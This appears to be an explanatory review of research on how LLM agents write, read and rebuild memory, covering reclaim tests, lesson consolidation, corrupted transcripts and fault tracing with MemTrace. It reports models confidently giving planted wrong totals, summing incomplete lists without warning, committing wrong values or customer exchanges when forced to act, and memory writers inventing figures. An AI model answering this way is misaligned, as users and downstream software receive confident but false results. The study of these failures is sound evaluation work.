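In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The correct total before tax is $28 + $18 = $46. In the first session, the researcher plants the false statement that the pens come to $27, and the model arrives at $28 + $27 = $55. Up to eight further turns reuse the wrong figure. The new session starts with a note about the first, and the user says the pens subtotal looks wrong and asks for the corrected total.

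The researcher varied what the note contains:

- A conclusion-only note records that the total was $55.
- A padded note also gives only the $55, with filler to make it as long as the source note.
- A source note lists the items, quantities and prices and leaves out the total.
- A blank note has neither the items nor the total.

The padded note is the equal-length control. The score needs no judge model, because every problem has one exact answer:

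```
reclaim rate = trials that end with the exact correct answer / all trials
```

With heavily compressed notes, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 both had a reclaim rate of 0.00 from the conclusion-only and padded notes, but reached 0.99 and 1.00 from the source note. When the researcher compressed the notes only lightly, the "conclusion" notes still contained the items, and the source note lost its advantage.

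The researcher then kept each memory fixed and changed only the model that read it. Each figure in the table comes from 96 trials. The logic problems are puzzles about things like seating and ordering. The last row uses a memory that Mem0 built from the same sessions.

| Memory | Problems | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source note | Arithmetic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
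| Source note | Logic | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Conclusion-only note | Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conclusion-only note | Logic | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | Arithmetic | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The zeros for arithmetic are unsurprising, as the researcher acknowledges, because a note that contains only "$55" gives no clue to the quantities or prices needed to reach $46. The table is more useful for showing where the models differ. On the logic problems, a stronger model made better use of the source available to it.

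Mem0's row doesn't fit the rule that a more capable model helps whenever the source survives. Mem0 kept the items, but each memory also contained an average of 38 numbers that never appeared in the session. Some were correctly calculated, while others were invented, such as a pen count made up to fit the planted error. Opus was hardly better than Llama at picking out the few figures that mattered.

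### When only part of the source survives

The researcher also claims that a stronger reader helps most when the memory has kept part of the source. The main evidence comes from longer shopping lists squeezed into a note of fixed length. Opus's lead over Llama started at zero for short lists, rose to 0.46 and fell back to zero once the lists had outgrown the note. These are some of the results for notes of up to 600 characters:

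| Items bought | Items in the note | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 14 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers don't support the claim. The 0.46 gap appeared at 14 items, when the note still held the whole list. Llama was failing at long addition, so a better reader helped by adding correctly. Once one item was missing, all three models scored zero, because an exact total needs every item.

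The logic problems are better evidence, because their conclusion-only notes sometimes kept a garbled clue from the original puzzle. At the heaviest compression, Grok recovered the answer 50% of the time, compared with 12% when it had only the list of possible answers. Llama did so 5% of the time, below its 17% with the list alone. A capable model can evidently use a fragment when the puzzle has few possible answers, but not always. Opus scored 0% on logic problems from conclusion-only notes.

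### A wrong note can be worse than a blank one

A reader that can't recover the true total can still say so. The researcher gave eight models the conclusion-only note and the blank one, and counted how often each model stated a wrong total as its answer:

| Model | Conclusion-only note | Blank note |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 86% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0% |
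| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

For half the models, a note with the wrong total was worse than no information. The other half declined to answer in both conditions. Size doesn't explain the split, because the small GPT-4o mini declined to answer as reliably as GPT-5.4.

The models' wrong answers had different causes, which a count of wrong answers alone would not show. All of Grok's repeated the planted total, so they were memory-borne errors. Only 45% of DeepSeek's and 38% of Qwen's did. The rest were new wrong numbers, so they were hallucinations by the model reading the memory, even though the note had prompted many of them. When Qwen had no figures to work from, it gave wrong totals more than half the time.

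A model may also abstain on one task but not on another. In a test with real dialogues about bookings, the note gave a wrong time and the user asked for the right one. Opus, which had never stated a wrong total on the arithmetic problems, put the wrong time on its answer line in 49% of trials. It described the time as unverified in every case, but a program that reads only the time would still make the booking.

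### When the form requires an answer

Software often asks a model to fill in a form with fixed fields, or to call a tool, and then uses whatever value it gets without reading the model's prose. The researcher repeated the arithmetic test with two such forms.

The first form let the model enter "INSUFFICIENT" in place of a total. The four models that had abstained in prose abstained again. Grok's wrong answers fell from 57% to zero, while Llama's rose from 17% to 48%, apparently because Llama had hedged in prose but committed to a total on the form.

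The second form accepted only a number. Given the conclusion-only note, GPT-5.4 entered the planted total in 72% of trials, GPT-4o mini in 81%, Opus in 85% and Sonnet in 100%. None of the four had entered it when they could decline. With the blank note and the same form, no model entered the planted total. The models that filled in a number made up an arbitrary one, and Sonnet still left half the forms without a number.

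An evaluator who tests a new reader in a chat window may therefore conclude that it handles bad memories safely, and then deploy it behind a form where it can't. A simple remedy is to let the form's field accept "unknown" and have the software pass those cases to a person. This doesn't repair the memory, but it lets a cautious model withhold an answer.

The researcher found the same pattern in tau-bench, another team's benchmark. An agent handles customer-service requests for a shop, and the benchmark scores it by comparing the shop's final database with the correct one. The researcher adapted 12 cases in which a customer exchanges or changes a single item. Across eight models, the agent took the right action in 76% of trials with a source note, 6% with a conclusion-only note, 4% with a padded one and 3% with a blank one. With the source note, the rate depended on the model's reading ability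 and ranged from 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 100% for GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

In a further version, every model had to take some action on the basis of the conclusion-only note. One condition included a tool for transferring the customer to a person, and the other didn't. The table shows how often four of the models made a wrong exchange:

| Model | Transfer available | No transfer available |
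|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 7% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 4% |

In trials without the transfer tool, Opus refused to act at least 75% of the time. GPT-4o mini and three Llama models made the wrong exchange 78% to 96% of the time even with the tool, although GPT-4o mini had abstained throughout the arithmetic test. These rates are rough because they come from only 12 underlying cases. The smallest Llama model also acted wrongly in 92% of trials with a blank note, so the note didn't cause all the wrong actions.

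### How far other studies agree

The reclaim results come from one researcher's preprint, and most of the test problems are synthetic. Apart from the misreading of the 0.46 gap, some of the preprint's figures are inconsistent. For example, Opus's score with one automatically written source note is 0.86 in one place and 0.96 in another. In the main comparison, the difference between notes with and without the source is too large for such errors to matter.

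*MoM* (2026) comes closest to an independent replication. It tests a memory system that can keep old versions of a fact. In 140 histories, a mistaken update replaced a correct value, and the user later said that the new value was wrong but didn't repeat the old one. The system restored the correct value every time if it had kept the old version, and never if it had deleted it. Graphiti, another memory system, kept the old value but marked it as invalid. It also never restored the correct value, because it had no operation for making the old one valid again.

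*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) compared models from different developers more directly. It gave each model either correct or distorted memories and kept the rest of the prompt the same. In one distorted memory, a plan to build an academy had become a claim that the user was already building it. On questions that depended on the memory, the distortions raised the failure rate by 93.0 percentage points for a Gemma model, 92.2 for a Llama model and 83.8 for a Qwen model. The increase therefore differed by at most 9.2 points between models.

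The same problem occurs when agents work in sequence. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), each agent leaves a note for the next, and facts missing from the note seldom reappear. An early agent may leave out an observation because its importance isn't clear yet, so the observation never reaches a more capable successor that might have understood it.

### What a better reader can and can't fix

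Lin and colleagues give a numerical example of both parts. An agent plans three projects, Quince, Rue and Verbena. There is a 1/2 chance that Quince is finished and, independently, a 1/2 chance that Rue has a valid audit receipt. Verbena can go ahead only if Quince is finished and Rue's receipt is valid. The loss from a wrong decision is 1/4 for Quince, 1/4 for Rue and 1/2 for Verbena. The memory records whether Quince is finished but has lost Rue's receipt.

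| What the agent knows | Expected cost with the best possible reader | Expected cost with a reader that falls back on a default plan if anything is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Quince only | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Quince and Rue | 0 | 0 |

With the weaker reader, the memory seems worthless because the loss is 3/8 with or without it. Upgrading the reader lowers the loss to 1/4, but further upgrades won't help. The remaining loss disappears only when the agent retrieves the receipt from the archive, and with the receipt even the weaker reader makes no mistakes.

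Switching to a better model can reduce errors of the first kind. If the April entry for Lisbon is in the prompt and the agent invents a budget of $1,800, a better model may report the entry's $1,500 instead. If both the March and April entries are there, it may notice the conflict and use the later one, although in the Memory Trust Gap study a false date misled the larger models most. A better model may also read an awkward source more accurately. In the booking dialogues, where the notes kept the user's own words, the reclaim rate rose from 0.46 with Llama to 0.68 with Sonnet and 0.97 with Opus.

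Stronger readers also kept to a correct record more often. In one reclaim test, the note contained the correct items, but the user supplied invented working to support the wrong total. Llama kept to the correct total in 27% of trials, Sonnet in 90% and Opus in 100%.

Switching to a better model sometimes helps only if the memory changes too. When a source note had lost part of a shopping list, Opus added up the remaining items and gave the total without a warning in all 96 trials. The researcher then added a line to the note stating how many of the original items it contained, which gave the models a way to check whether the list was complete. With that line, Opus pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama did so in only six.

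If the words about flights are gone and the agent can't access the March message, a better model can only ask the user or admit that it doesn't know. If the April message never reached the agent, a better model can't recover its contents either, and it has no reason to ask because the $1,200 entry looks complete.

A model that notices an error in its memory may still leave it there for the next session. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a travel agent whose memory listed the airline for a user's flight as Qantas when it was ANA. The error had come from another user's record and had spread to a summary of the trip. A repair method that relied on a language model's judgement corrected the immediate answer to ANA but left the summary unchanged, and the error came back.

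## Changing the model that writes the memory

A new writer model affects only the records it writes after it is installed, while a new reader model affects every answer from then on. Suppose the developers of the travel assistant upgrade the writer in June. The old writer saved "Lisbon trip budget: $1,200" without the words about flights, and that entry stays unchanged until someone rebuilds it from the March message. They can't rebuild it if the product deletes conversations after extracting the facts.

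Testing a writer also takes more work than testing a reader. Each writer has to process the same conversations from the beginning, and one reader model then answers the same questions from each memory store. Many studies use one model for both jobs, so their results show the combined effect of changing the writer and the reader.

### Correct solutions that became bad lessons

Agents that carry out tasks often save lessons as well as facts. After each task, the writer reads the record of what the agent did (an episode) and rewrites the stored lessons, which the agent uses on its next task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of this consolidation over many rounds. Its main test uses puzzles from the ARC-AGI Stream set. The solver sees examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another and writes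 a short program that makes the same change to new grids.

The experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from correct solutions to those puzzles, so the source records contained no mistakes. It either processed all 19 solutions in a single update (the one-pass condition) or updated the lessons after each puzzle (the step-by-step condition). GPT-5.4 then tried the puzzles again with every lesson in its prompt, so a failed search could not leave any out.

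After ten rounds, the solver with the step-by-step lessons solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles, or 53%. With the one-pass lessons it solved 18. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body gives it as the success rate, which matches the figures.)

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the step-by-step lessons averaged 55.8%, close to the original result. But the one-pass lessons averaged only 70.0%, so the gap between the two schedules shrank from 42 points to 14. Writing everything in one pass is evidently less safe than the first run suggested.

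The starting point of 100% also exaggerates the fall, because a model that has solved a puzzle once may fail it the next time. A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory in at least half of ten runs:

| Lessons in the prompt | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

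By this measure, performance fell by 20 points rather than 47 over ten rounds. The first round hardly changed average accuracy, but GPT-5.4 now failed the same third of the puzzles in all ten runs. It must have solved the other 22 more reliably than before, about 83% of the time, so an evaluation that reported only the average would have missed both changes.

Longer prompts don't explain the decline. When Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points.

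### How a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues found three faults in the lessons. One is that the model writing them often merged solutions to different types of puzzle into one rule when it had to turn every batch of eight into lessons. The puzzles come in six types, such as those about the largest object in the grid and those about objects inside a frame. When the model could keep solutions as they were, it eventually kept examples of all six types, although this took 568 puzzles.

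Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply, as the rule about Thorne's clockwork automatons did. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, some tasks require the agent to put an object somewhere, and others require it to clean the object first. When lessons no longer specified which kind of task they were for, they misled the agent on the other kind. The problem grows as a store covers more tasks. On a sequence of 15 science tasks, a store combining lessons from all of them gained overgeneralised entries about five times as fast as separate stores did, according to a model acting as judge.

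The third fault is overfitting, in which a lesson describes the particular examples the writer saw but not the method behind them. After many updates on one type of puzzle, the solver could still do exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

A single bad lesson can do noticeable harm. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results when it should have bought the item. Deleting that routine raised the success rate, so the failures it had caused were memory-borne errors. The model that wrote the memory had turned useful experience from the original episodes into bad advice.

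The solver, which reads the memory, causes some of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve its instructions, its accuracy with a degraded set of lessons rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best-performing instructions told the solver to treat the lessons as hints that might be wrong.

### Which part of the update does the damage

Zhang and colleagues fed the model that writes the memory 400 solved puzzles one at a time and restricted what it could do at each memory update. They then tested GPT-5.4 on 50 new puzzles of the same types. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of them.

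| What the writer could do | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not reword them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Nothing (the solver received the original solutions) | 76.6% |

The model that writes the memory seems to have done more harm by building on its earlier mistakes than by rewording old text. Ending the rewriting in place gained 6.8 points, which could be chance, since the 43.2% result varied by about that much between runs. Hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20 points. The table therefore doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging step.

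Hiding the old lessons is impractical, however, because a writer that can't see them saves the same lesson repeatedly. When updates came in batches of eight, its store grew to almost five times as many entries and eventually exceeded the context window. Larger batches are a more practical improvement. A writer that could rewrite its lessons but updated them only after every 32 puzzles reached 59.0%.

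The best lessons scored 70.0%, and solutions kept as code scored 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to information lost when the writer first summarised each solution. Much of that information may have been the code itself, since solutions kept as descriptions in words scored 70.4%, almost the same as the best lessons.

Keeping the original episodes also worked well outside the puzzles. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 91% of tasks with short logs of past attempts in its prompt, 57% to 75% with three methods that write lessons, and 52% with no memory. The logs were summaries too, but each covered one attempt and they were never merged. Because accumulating logs will eventually fill any prompt, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the episodes and still writing lessons, but only selectively.

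Letting the model decide when to write lessons isn't a dependable solution. Zhang and colleagues report cases where agents with that choice did much better than agents forced to write lessons. But in their ten-run averages after 400 puzzles, the agents with a choice did better at one batch size and worse at the other two.

### Whether stronger models avoid the decline

Four newer models had full control of their own memory in another test. Working through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, they could inspect, revise and delete whatever they had saved. The table shows their accuracy on 50 puzzles:

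| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. GPT-5.5, the best solver, gained one puzzle from its memory and then lost six. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished with more correct answers than it had without memory. Chance would produce some decline from the peak, because the peak is the best of several scores and each puzzle is worth 2 points. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell by 11 puzzles, which is harder to attribute to chance.

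Zhang and colleagues conclude that a more capable model moves the peak but doesn't prevent the decline, though their other results suggest it can make the decline smaller. They ran seven existing memory systems, including Mem0, LangMem and Letta, with GPT-5.4-mini and then with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. On WebShop, the average drop from peak to step 400 was 12.6 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 2.9 with Sonnet, and all seven systems lost less with Sonnet. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, the average drop was 20.0 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 10.9 with Sonnet, but Mem0 lost more with Sonnet (20 points) than with GPT-5.4-mini (6).

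These comparisons changed the writer and the reader together, but a further test changed only the writer. GPT-5.4 wrote a good set of lessons for ALFWorld, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated them from the same episodes. The lessons became less useful to all three of the Qwen3.5 models that read them. Further rewriting by any model might have had that effect, but a developer who moves memory maintenance to a cheaper model should check that the existing records stay useful.

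### Stronger writers in systems that store facts

In their tests of memory systems, Garg and colleagues changed the model that writes the memory but kept gpt-5-mini as the reader. They ran each system with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 as the writer. In all four systems, the stronger models brought no improvement on most of the tasks and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Garg and colleagues explain that models with better reasoning can write long-winded memories, which clutter the reader's prompt. They conclude that the design of these systems limits performance more than the model's intelligence does.

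Long entries plausibly explain some of the losses. Garg and colleagues found that systems with longer entries tended to do worse when an answer depended on several preferences from different conversations, because an entry about many things is harder for a similarity search to match with a question. But longer entries tended to help on the harder questions about conditions, such as when someone will paint a teacup. If stronger writers mainly wrote more, they should have done better on those questions.

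The system's design may explain those cases better. If its instructions say to break an essay into short, separate facts, any model that follows them can put a habit in one entry and its condition in another. Most of the internal models were small, so the test doesn't show what the largest models would do.

### When a better writer does help

The reclaim experiments described earlier give some evidence for upgrading the writer. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) prompted the writer to keep the facts needed to work out an answer but leave out the answer itself. With Llama 3.1 8B as the writer, the reclaim rate ranged from 0.49 to 0.88, depending on the kind of problem and the reader. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and read the notes, the rate was 1.00 on 32 arithmetic problems.

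Changing the writer raises the score by less than that range suggests, because the 0.49 comes from logic problems with Llama as the reader. On arithmetic, Sonnet scored 0.88 with Llama's notes and 0.12 higher with its own.

A larger gain came with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, whose memory keeps a running summary of the conversation and has no special instruction to keep sources. With Llama as the reader, replacing the Llama writer with Sonnet raised the reclaim rate on arithmetic from 0.38 to 0.88. Sonnet kept the quantities and prices that Llama had tended to drop. Keeping Llama's summaries and upgrading the reader to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the rate only to 0.75, so a developer who could upgrade only one of the two would have done better to upgrade the writer.

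The same upgrade didn't fix Mem0, where Sonnet invented more material than Llama had. The difference is probably that a running summary lets the model choose what matters, so a better model can choose better, while Mem0 has the model extract separate facts. Kwon had already found that the useful figures were getting lost among numbers the model had added. This fits Garg and colleagues' view that a system's design can cancel out the benefit of a better model.

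### False details in the conversation

A writer can also save errors already in the text. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) measured how well a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, filters them out. The title refers to the hypothesis that dreams help the brain generalise by replaying the day in a distorted form. Zou tested whether distorted text would do the same for an agent, but it didn't help the agent apply what it had learned to new tasks.

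The agent went through ten simulated days, each with about 130,000 tokens of conversation from LongMemEval. Every night, Opus read the day's transcript and its existing memory and decided what to add, update or merge. A size limit forced it to leave out most of the text. Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted up to 40% of the messages. Some runs received plausible false details; for example, a question about which US state grows the most peaches became one about cherries. Others received passages or scattered words from *Moby-Dick*.

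After the tenth night, Opus answered 84 questions from its memory alone. The figures are averages over three different histories:

| What the memory was based on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Clean transcripts | 76% |
| Transcripts with *Moby-Dick* text in 40% of messages | 76% |
| Transcripts with false details in 40% of messages | 60% |
| The most recent messages only, with no rewriting | 14% |

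Opus identified the random text as out of place. In the one run that Zou checked, the memory Opus wrote contained nothing from the novel and 112 notes that marked content as corrupted, although Opus's instructions never mentioned corruption. In a run with false details, the memory contained one such note.

Opus could have caught some of the false details, because the correct version often survived in another message. When at least one message with the answer was intact and another was corrupted, it answered 79% of the questions correctly in the *Moby-Dick* runs but only 40% in the runs with false details. It stored the wrong value as fact instead of recording that the two messages disagreed. The rewriting prompt may have encouraged this, because it told the model to keep the newer version whenever something had changed, and a false detail in a later message looks like a change.

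Zou planted these errors, so the results measure how well Opus screens what it reads and are little evidence of how often it invents things. They suggest that a better writer offers limited protection against an ordinary-looking mistake. If the user mistypes the Lisbon budget as $1,300, nothing about the figure would lead the writer to reject it.

The clean runs, which had no planted errors, also give an idea of how much a strong writer loses. Zou asked each question in the evening, with the day's transcript available, and again the next morning from memory alone. Accuracy was 8 points lower in the morning. After ten nights, facts from the early days had fared no worse than recent ones, which seems to conflict with the steady decline Zhang and colleagues found. But Opus had rewritten its memory only ten times, compared with hundreds of updates in their tests, and any item it didn't mention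 stayed unchanged. It was also saving facts about a user, which a writer can copy, whereas a lesson has to be worked out from several examples.

### Rebuilding old memories after an upgrade

A developer who installs a better writer can leave the old entries alone, have the new model rewrite them, or build new ones from the original conversations. Rewriting needs only the store and can make entries clearer and easier to find, but it can't recover information missing from the store, because the data-processing inequality applies to writers as well as readers. A new writer given only "Lisbon trip budget: $1,200" can't determine whether flights are included, and might make the entry worse by adding a guess. If it also has the March message, it can restore the missing words.

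*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) proposes a way to compare these options under the same resource limits. One repair rebuilds an agent's notes from the saved conversations, and another rewrites them using only the existing store. Both are compared with a fresh memory that the new model builds under the same conditions, to show how much of the possible improvement each repair achieves.

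In a separate test in the same study, an old and a new model each build a memory from the same 48 histories, and then both models read both memories. This can distinguish a poor memory from an unfamiliar one. If both models do better with the new model's memory, that memory is better. If each model does best with its own memory, the problem is a mismatch in style, and rewriting the old memory in the new model's style might be enough. Two systems that use the raw conversations serve as controls, because their stored text doesn't depend on which model writes the memory.

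Rebuilding a large store can be expensive. Zou's 30 runs cost about $1,990 in calls to Claude Opus 5.5, or $66 for each ten-day history, including the test questions and the planted errors. A company with a million users couldn't spend close to that much on each one. It could rebuild the most important entries first, such as allergies and payment details, or use a cheaper model to write the memory and check a sample of its work.

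Rebuilding the memory is a chance for the new writer to process the conversation history in larger batches. Replaying every conversation in small steps would repeat the conditions under which Zhang and colleagues found the most damage. The new writer also needs the date of each message, so that the April budget replaces the March one.

A rebuilt memory will still contain any errors in the conversations. In the *HaluMem* example, the assistant wrongly named Mark as one of the user's supportive friends, and a new writer could easily save his name again. A rebuild can also undo corrections that a user made by hand in the product's settings. Those corrections may not appear in any conversation, in which case the new writer would bring back the old mistakes.

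None of this is possible once the conversations are gone. Zou's prompt tells the model each night that the day's transcript will no longer exist in the morning. If a product really does delete its transcripts every night, a better model can't reread them later to write a more accurate memory.

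## Tracing a single wrong answer back through the run

A developer investigating one complaint can rarely replay months of conversation with a different writer model, so they have to work from what the system recorded at the time. Most software logs every operation in the order it ran, but a memory error is hard to trace in a plain log because its cause may lie many sessions before the answer.

Suppose the travel assistant saved the April budget correctly, as $1,500 excluding flights. In June the user mentioned Lisbon again, and the update step dropped "excluding flights" when it rewrote the entry. In September the assistant subtracted a $450 flight from the budget. The end of the log shows that the search found the right entry and the subtraction was correct. The faulty rewrite is hundreds of turns earlier, among updates about restaurants and dentists, and nothing in the log links it to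 the September answer.

Logs are also long. *MemTrace* recorded four memory systems, and each produced more than a million tokens of logs. The more elaborate systems produced nearly ten million, which is more than most language models can read at once.

### A graph of what each step read and wrote

The *MemTrace* researchers recorded each run as a graph of variables and operations. A variable is a piece of text, such as a message, a memory entry, a search result or an answer. An operation is a step that reads some variables and writes others, such as a call to a language model or a search. When an update changes an entry, the graph keeps the old and new versions as separate variables. In simplified form, the September error looks like this:

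```
April message               → extract → "Lisbon: $1,500, excluding flights"
that entry + June message   → update  → "Lisbon: $1,500"
new entry + Sept. question  → search  → prompt → answer
```

The faulty update is now two links from the answer, however many turns lie between them.

Developers collect these graphs by adding tracing statements to the memory system's code, so the graph contains only what they chose to trace. They also choose how finely to divide the work. EverMemOS, one of the four systems, runs a search, asks a model whether the results are sufficient and may then search again. If the needed entry is missing and the model judged the results sufficient, either the search or the model's judgment could be at fault. The researchers treated the whole sequence as one operation to avoid arguing over such cases, so a diagnosis can't show which step failed.

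### The earliest decisive fault

Several operations in one run may have gone wrong, so an investigator needs a rule for choosing between them. *MemTrace* looks for the earliest decisive faulty operation, written o\*. Let G be the graph of a run, and let Z(G) be 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

```
o* = the earliest faulty operation o for which
       every operation upstream of o worked correctly, and
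       Z(G with o corrected and every step downstream of o ideal) = 0
```

In the Lisbon case, the April extraction was correct. If the June update had kept the words about flights, an ideal search and an ideal reader model would have given the right answer in September, so the update is the decisive fault.

The researchers imagine the ideal steps rather than rerun the system, because a rerun may involve hundreds of later turns and a later step may fail again. Jiang and colleagues did put a corrected output into the system and check the new answer. The two approaches can disagree. If the search would have missed the Lisbon entry even with the right wording, a rerun would still fail and the update would look harmless, but under the ideal rule the update is still to blame.

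Taken literally, the rule can also count an irrelevant mistake as decisive. Suppose the agent invents a budget of $1,800 although the correct entry is in its prompt, and the search has also returned an entry that misspells the name of the user's dentist. The misspelling is upstream of the answer. If it were corrected and the reader model were ideal, the answer would be right, so the misspelling qualifies as decisive. In practice this doesn't happen, because the error types cover only information that the question needs.

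Some failures have no single decisive fault. If a question asks for the combined Lisbon and Denver budgets and separate updates have damaged both entries, correcting only one still leaves the total wrong. For such cases, the researchers define a decisive set as the smallest group of faults that must be corrected together to fix the answer. Their search method doesn't yet look for these sets.

### Searching for the fault

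A real case shows how the search works. Mem0 had stored that a user bought a new tennis racket at a sports store downtown. A later update turned this into an entry about improving the user's tennis with a new racket, and the store was gone. A question then asked where the racket came from. A language model searching the graph for the cause would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It combines the question with the correct answer and uses them to find up to eight original messages that probably contain the fact. These messages and the question go on a list.
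2. It takes the earliest item on the list, here the message about the purchase, and inspects the operations that read it. The extraction step saved the place of purchase correctly, so the model adds the resulting entry to the list.
3. When it reaches that entry, it inspects the operations that used it and finds the update that removed the sports store. It reports an update error and stops.

The search starts at the source message and moves forward because a lost fact leaves little trace near the answer. Someone who started from the agent's reply would find only the vague entry about improving the user's tennis, with no sign that it had once contained more.

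A simpler variant drops the links between variables and gives the model a keyword search over all the recorded operations. The model tends to search for words from the correct answer, which often leads straight to the final search or the final prompt. This quickly finds a fault in either step but is misleading if the fault happened months earlier.

### Error types

*MemTrace* defines five types of error, not counting faulty reference answers and faulty judging. It tests Mem0, EverMemOS, a plain store of conversation chunks, and a long-context system that keeps the conversation in a prompt of up to 32,000 tokens.

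| Type | What happened to the needed information | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | It never entered any memory entry | Often in Mem0, rarely in EverMemOS, never in the plain store, which has no extraction step |
| Update | An entry held it until an update removed or weakened it | Mem0 in particular |
| Deletion | The system deleted the entry | No cases |
| Retrieval | It was in the store but not in the retrieved text | Often in Mem0, EverMemOS and the plain store |
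| Response | It reached the reader model, which still answered wrongly | All four systems |

The retrieval errors occurred partly because the set-up limited each search to ten entries. The absence of deletion errors is weak evidence that deletion is safe, because deletions made up about 1% of Mem0's changes to its store.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 summarise the diagnoses for Mem0. In one update error from the summary, a man went to two car shows, and when he mentioned the later visit, Mem0 overwrote its record of the earlier one. In another, the text of an entry about a piece of artwork stayed almost the same, but its date changed from August to October. The summary relies on automatic diagnoses, though, so some of its examples may be wrong.

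Stale values don't have their own error type. If the April message raises the Lisbon budget and the system does nothing, the mistake counts as an extraction error, because the April figure never entered the store. It isn't an update error by the definition above, because no update removed anything. If the system saved the April figure but also kept the March entry, the mistake is a retrieval error if the search didn't return the April entry and a response error if it did. A developer who wants to count failures to remove old values would therefore have to look among extraction, retrieval and response errors.

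### From 1,514 wrong answers to 160 cases

To test automatic diagnosis, the researchers needed cases where people had already found the fault. They ran the four systems, all using GPT-4.1 mini, on conversations from three benchmarks, LoCoMo, LongMemEval and RealMem. An automatic judge, Claude Opus 4.5, marked 1,514 answers wrong.

Annotators then went through each system's wrong answers in random order until they had found 40 that the system itself had caused, for a total of 160 cases. They set aside 67 answers where the benchmark was at fault and three where the judge was. In one LoCoMo question, about how many games a man called John had mentioned winning, the reference answer was six but the listed evidence supported only five.

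The annotators didn't check all 1,514 cases. Of the 230 they settled, 70 (30%) weren't system errors. A developer who starts tracing without checking the reference answer could easily spend time looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

The labels were made carefully but are still open to dispute. Three members of the research team labeled each case independently and discussed it if no majority emerged. Before discussion, pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of cases, most often on those from Mem0 and EverMemOS. Their software could also show them suggestions from a simple automatic diagnosis, which may have influenced some of the labels. Because each system contributed exactly 40 cases, the collection doesn't show how common each error is overall.

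### How often the diagnosis is right

GPT-5.4 diagnosed the 160 cases by searching the graph, using the keyword variant or reading the last 600,000 tokens of the log. The table shows the percentage it diagnosed correctly.

| | End of the log | Graph search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact operation: long-context system | 0.0 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| Exact operation: plain store | 52.5 | 65.8 | 87.5 |
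| Exact operation: Mem0 | 5.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
| Exact operation: EverMemOS | 17.5 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
| **Exact operation: all cases** | 18.75 | 38.13 | 46.25 |
| **Error type: all cases** | 51.88 | 54.38 | 53.75 |

All three methods identified the right type of error a little over half the time, so for a rough diagnosis, searching the graph is almost no better than reading the end of the log. Graph search is better at finding the exact operation that caused the error, particularly in Mem0, where many faults occur early. In EverMemOS, it got the type right in 55% of cases but found the operation in only 7.5%.

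Keyword search found more of the exact operations overall and used about 300,000 tokens per case, compared with 1.9 million for graph search. But it depends more on a capable model. With GPT-4.1 mini, it found the right operation in 9.4% of cases, while graph search found it in 14.2%. Irrelevant entries in the retrieved text often misled the smaller model, which treated the search as successful and attributed the error to the extraction step.

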